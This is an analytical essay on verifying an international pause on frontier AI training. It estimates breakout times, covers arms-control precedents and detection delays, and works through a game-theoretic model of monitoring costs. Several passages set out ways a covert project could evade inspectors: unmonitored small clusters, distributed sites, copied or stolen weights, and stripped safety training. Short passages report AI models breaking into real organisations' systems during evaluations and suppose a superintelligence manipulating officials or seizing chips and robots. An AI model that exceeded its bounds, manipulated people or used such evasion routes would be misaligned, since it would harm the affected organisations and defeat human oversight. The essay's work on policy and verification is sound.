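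A covert project might not get the full benefit. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help large runs much more than small ones. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that such improvements can even do harm at small scale. A project restricted to small experiments could therefore reject an idea that would have worked well in a large run. However, Epoch AI attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, which a covert project could copy as easily as anyone else.

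Starting from existing weights saves even more, because the violator can skip pretraining, the longest part of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

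The MIRI draft addresses this case with a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Half a million chips would pass it in under nine minutes. More worryingly, a cluster of 16 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would reach it in six months. The cap's effectiveness would then depend on inspectors finding very small clusters, or on further training at that scale not being dangerous.

A developer can also use existing models through distillation, which trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less computation than training on raw text. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance for about 3 per cent of the training computation. BERT was small by current standards, so the reduction may not be as large for a frontier model. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it helps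 a violator catch up with existing systems more than surpass them.

Spreading a run over many sites usually slows training, because the sites have to exchange data over ordinary connections. It can still shorten the breakout by removing the need for one large data centre. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the original draft prohibited such networks but did not deal with them adequately, because each site could fall below the reporting threshold and look innocent by itself. After simulating large distributed runs, MIRI added a limit on a cluster's memory, which it says would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites.

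The resulting network would be hard to keep secret. Half a million H100-equivalents in clusters of 16 would be spread across more than 31,000 sites, and technicians would have to set up and maintain each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that nobody would report the sites. That seems right for a project of this size, though a violator that started from existing weights might need only a small fraction of the chips.

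### Why the FLOP requirement is neither fixed nor known

The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is a little arbitrary, but it is based on physics. The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on its design, and designs have improved, but no state can make a nuclear explosion from a few grams. Inspectors in 2026 can therefore use the same figure as inspectors in 2001.

An AI agreement has no equivalent. A FLOP figure applies only to particular algorithms, data, a starting model and an amount of reinforcement learning, and a violator can change all of these. People also disagree about which abilities are dangerous, and no one has built a superintelligence to measure. A model may turn out to be dangerous only after its developers have finished training it.

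Projections from a steady trend can be badly wrong, as recent data from OpenAI show. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how poorly they predict text they have not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A projection from the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated OpenAI's later progress.

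The cause of OpenAI's gain matters for an agreement because a limit on FLOP would have prevented the gain if most of it came from larger runs, but would have allowed much of it if most came from better algorithms. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing capacity it already had. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, which used a small set of test data from OpenAI's own code. Without figures for the computation behind each model, a loss curve cannot show how much of the gain came from larger runs.

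Pachocki suggested that companies could agree on limits based partly on loss, which would at least account for better pretraining algorithms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much that omission matters. Among open-weight models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over to the leading companies' private models. If it did, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

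A government can still estimate breakout time, but it has to choose the size of training run that worries it and give the answer as a range. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need six days if 10^26 FLOP were enough and 19 months if it took 10^28, plus the time needed to turn the weights into a usable capability. That range is much wider than the one for the 2015 Iran deal, where analysts disagreed over whether breakout would take seven months or twelve. The estimate varies a hundredfold because the FLOP required is uncertain by that much, and better intelligence about the violator's chips would not reduce that uncertainty.

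## From finished weights to usable capability

An AI breakout may be complete before the training run ends or some time after. Nuclear negotiators could settle on 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the end point of a breakout. In an AI agreement, the right end point depends on what the violator wants the model for and whether anyone could still take the model away.

### The steps after pretraining

After pretraining, a model does not reliably follow instructions or complete long tasks, so developers train it further. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on how the company trained and tested the model) called this further training "substantial" but gave no duration. Companies seldom publish the duration, so outsiders estimating breakout time have to guess it. A violator could skip the part that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. During training, Anthropic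 itself keeps "helpful only" versions without safeguards.

A violator would next want to test what the model can do and whether it follows orders. It could skip the many tests in a system card that help a company decide whether to release a model. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. This suggests that a violator in a hurry could finish the essential checks in about a day.

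Such quick checks can miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, once staff began using it, failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and developed new tests. A violator in the same position could lose weeks, or carry on with a model it did not fully control.

To do long tasks, a model also needs software that lets it run programs, keep notes and divide work among many copies of itself. A copy working this way is called an agent. No good public estimate exists of how long this software takes to build, but a violator could prepare it in advance using an older, legal model.

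The last requirement is enough chips to run the copies. By a rough calculation, the chips that trained the model are sufficient. A model performs about two FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a model with a trillion weights needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Chips are usually less efficient at this than at training. At an assumed utilisation of 10 per cent, one H100-equivalent produces about 50 tokens a second, a reasonable working speed for one agent. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could therefore run about half a million agents on the day its training run ended.

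### Working models before the run ends

Developers save snapshots of the weights during training, and each snapshot is a model they can run. Anthropic saw early in the training of Mythos Preview that it would probably be very capable, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. A violator could likewise start using a snapshot while training continued.

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics shows how short the interval can be. The company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of what happened next. On 1 September, OpenAI began trying the model on several famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's agents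 solved it on 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started, and another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

About nine days therefore passed between the start of training and a checked proof. OpenAI may have started from an existing base model and only trained it further in that time. If so, the example is less relevant to a project that has to train from scratch, but a violator might also have existing weights.

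On 6 October, less than six weeks after training began, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, with results on 372 problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI was still preparing the model for release.

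The model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems, but it was already very useful because OpenAI could try thousands of problems cheaply and have a computer check many of the proofs. Some mistakes still got through, and the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A violator could work in the same way on any task where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a computer, so a model becomes usable for those tasks well before it becomes reliable.

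Laboratories routinely use models internally before releasing them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), this period lasted about six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then offered only to selected partners. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. The tokens used to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's usual prices for another model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported Astra's release more than five weeks later.

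Other governments could not rely on a model's release to tell them that a breakout was complete. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally for its entire life and never release it. This may become more common as models get better at AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves, while a fifth expected public release.

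A model can also affect the outside world before its developer has finished testing it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that models from several companies, including Anthropic and Meta, got into the systems of real organisations during evaluations in 2026.

A state with enough uranium for a bomb still has to build it, so a government that used the nuclear breakout point as its deadline would usually have some time to spare. But if an AI agreement used the end of the training run as its deadline, the violator might by then have been using the model for weeks.

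### What each use needs besides computing

Cyber operations need little more than the model, chips and an internet connection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could independently discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Victims might notice an attack, but they would not necessarily know that a prohibited model had been used.

AI research can stay entirely inside the data centre. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the work that models already do within laboratories, including machine learning engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026 the company judged that Mythos Preview had not reached it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

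This use makes it particularly hard to say when a breakout is complete. A violator could train a model that was not itself dangerous and use it to find algorithms that would reduce the FLOP needed for the next run. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could substantially automate AI development, or cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. Their draft focuses on training because controls on inference would be more invasive.

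Short bursts of use would be difficult to catch even with such controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers how states could verify rules on AI development and deployment, but it concentrates on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. OpenAI's agents needed less than four days for the Navier–Stokes problem. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), about 10,000 of them worked at once. By the rough calculation above, running that many would take about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of the computing power of a covert project with 500,000.

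Most military and industrial uses take longer because they require building physical things. A model may design a better drone in an afternoon, but building an army of drones takes materials, power and factories, which satellites can detect. If the violator wants the model for such uses, the other parties have more time after the training run ends. Biological weapons are an exception, since a small, ordinary-looking laboratory might be enough to make them.

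### Whether a hidden project could win before anyone noticed

People who have debated Plan A disagree about how much protection this need for construction gives. The more optimistic argue that a covert project with the world's smartest model would still have no army. To get one, it would have to build robots, use them to build more robots and chip factories, and then mass-produce weapons. In a world with few robots and little computing, other governments would probably notice and could bomb the sites. On this view, the project could win in secret only if its model found a way around ordinary industry, such as microscopic machines that multiply in a basement.

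Scher and colleagues take that possibility more seriously. They think superintelligence might create entirely new kinds of technology, such as advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation. A campaign to manipulate officials would not need factories. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so this disagreement rests on guesses about what one could do. The optimists' argument is more convincing for a model somewhat better than its rivals than for one far beyond them.

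The argument also depends on how much the violator could take over instead of building. Under Plan A, the world would keep adding chips and would develop a large robot economy. A hidden model might help its owners move a few per cent of the legal chips out of reach of bombing and connect them to existing robots and drones. The owners could then skip most of the construction that would have exposed them. If an agreement dismantled the chip industry, they would have much less to seize.

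Plan A's defenders reply that a covert project would have too few chips to get ahead, and that better verification technology should rule out hidden projects by 2040. Having few chips matters much less if the project has stolen a leading model's weights, because it could then start near the frontier.

### Why copied weights are hard to take back

At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second internet connection could send them abroad in under 15 minutes. Every copy works as well as the original, whereas uranium used in one bomb is not available for another.

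Bombing a data centre during a training run can stop the run if the violator has not stored a recent snapshot elsewhere. If there is such a snapshot, the violator loses only the work done since it was saved and the chips needed to continue. Once a sufficiently capable version exists and someone has moved a copy elsewhere, bombing the data centre is too late to prevent the capability, even if the training run has not reached its planned end.

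It could still do some good, because weights are useless without chips. A violator that lost half a million chips could no longer run half a million agents. But a single copy of the model needs far less hardware. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has about 1.3 terabytes of memory. It could hold a model of this size and run perhaps 16 agents, although MIRI's later limit on memory might make this harder. Sixteen agents are unlikely to win a war, but they could do a lot of research in a year if it took about as much computation as OpenAI reported for its mathematics results.

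A violator that agreed to stop would have trouble proving that it had deleted every copy of the model. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with production records, but they have no comparable way to count copies of a file. The other parties might have to keep watching the violator's chips for as long as the model remained dangerous. In an ordinary race, newer models would soon overtake an old copy, but an agreement that held everyone else back would keep it valuable.

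The violator could also lose control of the copies. Delaney and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained a laboratory's weights could remove the safety training and use the model for their own AI research. Each copy gives thieves another target and other governments another chance to find evidence, so a careful violator would keep few. But one hidden copy is enough to preserve the capability, and a violator that expected an attack would have a strong reason to make one as soon as a snapshot was good enough. For cyber operations and AI research, it is therefore safest to treat the breakout as complete once such a snapshot exists.

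## How long detection, confirmation and response have taken

A violator may have a usable model within weeks of starting a training run, but parties to arms-control agreements have rarely responded to a violation that quickly. In the four cases below, a formal finding came between two months and almost four years after a clear sign of a violation, and an effective response took longer or never came.

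### Drawing up a time budget

A time budget gives a low and a high estimate for each step in the timing condition: first sign, confirmation, decision and response lag. It also needs an entry between confirmation and decision for a formal finding by whoever has the authority to make one. The total time can be less than the sum of the steps if the parties work on several at once, for instance by drafting sanctions while inspectors are still checking.

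The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains why a formal finding can take so long even when the evidence is good. Analysts can sort and compare what satellites and inspectors collect, but some of it will remain ambiguous, and the treaty may be unclear about what it forbids. Political leaders then have to judge whether the other country has broken the treaty, and they may hesitate because a finding commits them to respond.

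### Four findings and their dates

The table starts the clock at the first clear sign, because the date on which a violation began is often uncertain.

| Case | First clear sign | Formal finding | What followed | Sign to finding | Finding to what followed | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | August 2002: Natanz made public | September 2005 | December 2006: first UN sanctions | 37 months | 15 months | Agreeing what to do |
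| North Korea | February 1993: special inspection requested | April 1993 | October 2006: first nuclear test | 2 months | 13½ years | Agreeing what to do |
| Syria | September 2007: reactor destroyed | June 2011 | No UN sanctions over the reactor | 45 months | – | Proving |
| INF Treaty | Late 2011: US officials see a compliance problem | July 2014: US declares a violation | August 2019: US withdrawal | About 2½ years | 5 years | Seeing, then agreeing what to do |

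An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant while it was still under construction. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003, and by that November the agency had reported that Iran had concealed a centrifuge programme for 18 years. Proving the case took about 15 months from the group's revelation. The IAEA's 35-member board waited another 22 months to find Iran in non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with it. The delay had some benefit, since Iran suspended enrichment for much of that time. But Iran resumed enrichment early in 2006 and had enriched uranium to reactor grade by April, eight months before the first UN sanctions.

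The finding of non-compliance came quickly in North Korea's case. In 1992 the IAEA noticed that its plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration, and in February 1993 it asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. Refusing the inspection already broke North Korea's obligations, so the board did not have to prove that it had hidden plutonium. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI agreement could likewise make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, or presume that a party which refuses has something to hide. After the board's finding, the Security Council did little more than urge North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production for eight of the years before the first test, but no response ended the programme.

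Confirmation was slow in the Syrian case because the evidence was gone. Israel and the United States knew about the reactor by spring 2007 but did not tell the IAEA until after Israel had bombed it. Inspectors made one visit, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site, and Syria refused to let them return. The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

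The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. US officials believe that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile around 2008, about three years before they were confident enough to treat it as a compliance problem. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014, but did not publicly name the missile until 2017. Governments often hold back evidence in this way. *Verification Technologies* (1990), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, listed the risk of revealing monitoring capabilities among the drawbacks of confronting a violator. The chairman of a House hearing in late 2015 said that Congress had just directed the Pentagon to begin research on military responses. Russia had deployed the missile by the time the United States withdrew from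 the treaty.

These cases are a biased sample, since treaties that work produce few findings of violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and the START treaties on long-range missiles. INF inspections ended in 2001, before Russia is thought to have tested the missile. Iran, North Korea and Syria did not have the IAEA's strongest inspection rules in force when they hid their activities. An AI agreement with good inspections could therefore detect and prove violations better than these cases suggest. The cases give much less reason to expect its members to agree quickly on a response.

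### The START test

The Office of Technology Assessment reported broad agreement in Washington that START needed, at a minimum, to let the United States detect militarily significant violations in time to take corrective action. American officials could use this standard to judge in advance whether a time budget was good enough. They had to judge separately what intelligence agencies could see, how much a missed violation would matter, and whether the United States could counter it in time.

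The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) describes how different people made these judgments for the 1991 treaty. The intelligence agencies could count missiles in silos with near certainty, but they could neither confirm nor refute Soviet figures for missiles in storage. They judged only that the Soviets had no large programme to hide several hundred missiles or more. The military's Joint Staff concluded that the gaps in monitoring posed little military risk, and policy officials then declared the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable".

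The weak point was judging which violations would be militarily significant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to state how many hidden missiles would matter, and the committee complained that the Chiefs should have set a level before the intelligence agencies worked out how Russia might cheat. The next treaty, START II, had the same problem. Defense Secretary William Perry told senators in 1995 that a significant violation would involve many hundreds of extra warheads, but *Senate Executive Report 104-10* set a lower threshold without stating what it was. If nobody defines a significant violation in advance, officials can adjust the definition to suit the evidence or the politics.

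The United States could tolerate slow detection partly because it had countermeasures ready. According to the Senate report, putting more warheads on Trident submarine missiles and returning B-1B bombers to a nuclear role would be an acceptable interim response to as many as 2,500 additional Russian warheads. Each side already had thousands of warheads, so a few hundred more would not have changed the balance quickly. With AI, one finished model might be significant, and a government that had stopped its own training would have no equivalent to deploy.

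The test also only covers whether a government could respond in time, not whether it would, and this limit would apply equally to AI. The Congressional Research Service recalls that during the 1970s and 1980s many analysts expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, a speech against ratifying that treaty, DeSutter (2010) counted the difficulty of responding as part of whether verification is effective. That seems right whatever one thinks of New START, since finding a violation early does the violator little harm if the other parties then argue for years before responding.

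### How soon an AI violation might show

The delays below are rough inferences from how each proposed AI verification method works, assuming that inspectors have the access they need.

| Method | Likely time to a first sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, network taps or chip logs at declared sites | Hours to days | Much of the technology is unfinished |
| Checking records of chip use by re-running some of the work | Days to weeks | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
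| Cameras and regular chip counts | Days, or up to the interval between counts | Show where chips are, not what they compute |
| Random visits to declared sites | Weeks to months | Too few inspectors for many sites |
| Satellite searches for hidden sites | Months, or never | A data centre can look like other buildings |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Days to years | Depends on who knows and whether they talk |
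| National intelligence | Unpredictable | Hard to show to other governments |

Detection is most promising at declared sites. Inspectors can compare the work that a data centre reports with the capacity of its chips, a method called compute accounting. If the reported work uses only 60 per cent of the available chip-hours, the operator has to explain the other 40 per cent. Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors re-run part of the declared work on trusted machines to check that the results match. They doubt that power readings alone would expose a state trying to disguise a training run, though the readings would be more useful if inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

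Another option is to limit the data connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only enough external bandwidth to send text. It could still run a finished model efficiently, but could not easily join a large training run. To break out, a violator would first have to rewire the data centre, which would take time and could be seen on camera.

The fastest methods of detection are also the least ready. Scher and Thiergart thought one kind of tamper-resistant monitor could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once. Baker and colleagues likewise expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to need little preparation, but a violator could probably get around devices on or near the chips until researchers had made much more progress. An agreement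 signed soon would therefore depend heavily on people, and the first signs of a violation would often come slowly.

Visits alone would be too slow. Under New START, Russia received only 32 hours' notice of an inspection, and each side had five days to report changes such as moving a missile, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). But the treaty allowed only 18 inspections a year, and Russia had 27 facilities to inspect, by an Obama administration count that DeSutter quotes. Evenly divided, those inspections would have reached each facility every 18 months. That is tolerable for missiles that stay in service for decades. Under an AI agreement with 1,000 declared data centres and 20 visits a week, inspectors would reach each site about once a year, and even a five-day deadline for notifications is almost as long as some training runs.

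Hidden sites are much harder to detect. Because Russia opposed intrusive inspections, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposed verifying nuclear limits by remote sensing alone. A satellite can spot a new missile silo, but it cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing. The other parties' best chance of finding a hidden site may be to notice that chips are missing or to hear from someone involved.

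A simple calculation shows how much the second route depends on time. Suppose that 200 people know about a hidden project and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then

1 − 0.999^(200 × months).

At the assumed reporting rate, the chance that an informant exposes the project is about 4 per cent over a six-day run, 32 per cent over a 58-day run and 91 per cent over a year. The rate is invented, and a government could lower it by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. But at most rates, informants would be much more likely to expose the year of preparation before a run than the run itself. An agreement should therefore prohibit hiding chips or building a secret data centre, even if training has not started.

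### From the first sign to a response

We can use those delays to estimate how much time an AI agreement would need for detection, confirmation and response. The estimates below assume that its members have agreed on procedures and deadlines in advance.

| Step | Run at a declared site | Run at a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | 1–7 days | 3–24 months, or never |
| Confirmation | 1–3 weeks | 1–6 months |
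| Formal finding | 1–4 weeks | 1–3 months |
| Decision | 1–4 weeks | 1–3 months |
| Total before the response lag | 3–12 weeks | 6–36 months, or never |

Confirmation within a week is demanding but has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a state to admit challenge inspectors to a suspected site within about five days of being notified. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so the deadline is untested. On that timetable, inspectors would have perhaps two days left to work out what the chips had been doing. Allowing weeks for a finding and a decision is optimistic, given that those steps took years in Iran's case.

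Even so, the totals are long compared with many training runs. A million H100-equivalents at a declared site could complete 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. On the fastest schedule, the parties would decide on a response after 22 days, which leaves a week for it to take effect. On the slowest, they would decide almost two months after the run finished. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 58 days for the same run, so even the fastest schedule for a hidden site would be four months too late. The parties would have a reasonable chance of acting during the run only if the project needed 10^28 FLOP, which would take it 19 months. They would have less time in every case if an early snapshot were useful.

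In an overt breakout, expelling the inspectors would be enough to establish a violation, so almost all of the delay would come from choosing a response and waiting for it to work. Since such a run might last only three days, the parties would need to choose their response beforehand.

Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that if a run is found only after someone has trained and copied the model, the other parties learn what happened but get no warning. He wants data centres to report on their chips during a run, backed by a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity and by graduated consequences.

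### What technology can shorten

Better instruments can shorten detection and confirmation. On the fastest schedule for a declared site, these two steps take eight of the 22 days, so the political response would still take two weeks even with perfect instruments. In Iran's case, perfect instruments would have saved at most 15 of the 52 months between the exposure of Natanz and the first sanctions.

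Technology could also help indirectly by producing evidence that governments are willing to share. Much of the evidence against Russia's missile was secret, which made it easier for Russia to deny the accusation and for doubtful allies to wait. If both sides agreed on the sensors in a data centre and received the same readings, the accuser would not have to expose a spy or a satellite to prove its case.

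However, better monitoring may make an agreement harder to reach. Daley points out that records good enough to reveal a forbidden run may also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power or how its best laboratory works. A government worried about that will offer less data, its rival will remain uncertain and demand more access, and opponents of the deal can use the dispute to raise the standard of verification further. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate what could be detected with each number of inspections, but they could not tell either government how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

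The other delays are political, though good drafting can reduce them. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes the consultative bodies that US-Russian treaties set up to discuss suspected violations. New START's commission met twice in the treaty's first 11 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI agreement would need a body that could meet the same day a violation is suspected, a deadline for its finding, and a rule that refusing access counts as a violation. Its members could also authorise mild measures in advance, such as extra inspections or a pause in chip deliveries, to begin automatically if a party missed a deadline.

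Governments may be reluctant to accept such rules, which would take away some of their discretion. Baker and colleagues recommend caution where a verification device can also be used for enforcement, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect an innocent party from a false alarm or an abusive rival, but each approval takes time. A six-day run would leave no time for approvals, because if the first sign came after one day and confirmation took a week, the run would be over before the violation was confirmed.

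## How the time to respond shrinks while an agreement holds

Chips accumulate during a pause like Plan A's, so a prohibited project that would take a year today might take only six months if it started two years from now, even if every party complied until then. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built an economic model of this effect and used it to calculate how long two rivals could police a pause before monitoring cost them more than the pause was worth.

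### Why a constant lead gives less and less time

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. It can advance through its own research or through diffusion, which is anything it gains from the leader's work, such as by copying algorithms or distilling a leading model.

If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first but slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. The follower then has to rely on its own research, which is 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level.

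When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research on the day the leader stops. A catch-up time of 12 months and a lag of six imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.132.

If both countries pause, their models stay the same, so comparing them would show no change in the gap. But the catch-up time still shrinks under Gan's assumptions that computing capacity doubles every six months and that four times the capacity makes research twice as fast. After a year of compliance, the follower could do its own research twice as fast as at the start, which halves u and cuts the catch-up time to about 8.2 months. After two years, it is about 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds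 up during the catch-up itself, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

Catch-up time is a breakout time that ends when the follower reaches the leader's level. Gan's main example has no response lag, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

Governments would still have good reason to want a long pause. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race, 27 per cent with a 12-month mutual pause and 7 per cent with a 24-month one. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country builds AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. If the other country's AI development remained dangerous after that, a 24-month pause would leave the risk at 79 per cent.

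### The price of deterring a secret advance

Gan bases each country's payoff for each outcome on the value of surviving (set at 1) and of controlling the technology (set at 4). The countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

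If both countries pause, each expects a value of 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that breaks out successfully expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. Without monitoring, each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring produces findings at random times, at an average rate of m a month while a violation is under way. The chance that no finding arrives within a window of w months is e^(−mw), so the chance of catching the violator in time is 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely finding, the other country restarts its own programme and both race. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth more than waiting. A secret advance then has an expected payoff of

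e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0.

Complying is worth 2.5. It is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.68.

Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, and it measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. To deter a breakout, the monitoring rate must be at least ξ ÷ w, so halving the window doubles the minimum rate.

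The countries will pay for monitoring only up to a point. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m per country. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The rate needed for deterrence reaches that maximum when

w = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

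| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

In month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with 0.699, less than the 1.0 from racing, so both would rather race. Even before month 18.9, when compliance can be stable in the model, racing is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating as well.

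### What a 32 per cent chance of detection achieves

The monitoring in this example is weak. At the start of the pause, a finding takes 31 months on average, but the window for a response is only 12 months. The other country therefore has a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is still enough to deter a government with Gan's payoffs, because it would gain 0.7 by getting away with a breakout and lose 1.5 if caught.

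This is encouraging for anyone designing an agreement, since inspectors would not need to find nearly every violation. But a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It might try because it thought it had found a gap in the monitoring, or because it valued control more than its rival realised.

Preventing breakouts costs far more than deterring them. For only 10 per cent of breakouts to succeed at the start of the pause, the countries would need ln(10) ÷ 12 = 0.192 findings a month, six times the rate that deterrence requires. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. The most monitoring that both would pay for would catch only 49 per cent of breakouts in time. For them to pay for enough to catch 90 per cent, monitoring would have to become about 70 per cent cheaper.

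### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Response lag of one month | 14.8 |
| Response lag of two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
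| Follower has as much computing capacity as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can hold for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before anyone advancing in secret could catch up.

Gan's response lag starts at the finding, so it includes the time governments take to decide on a response. For a hidden site, one to three months is an optimistic estimate for the decision alone. A lag of only two months would bring the date forward by eight months.

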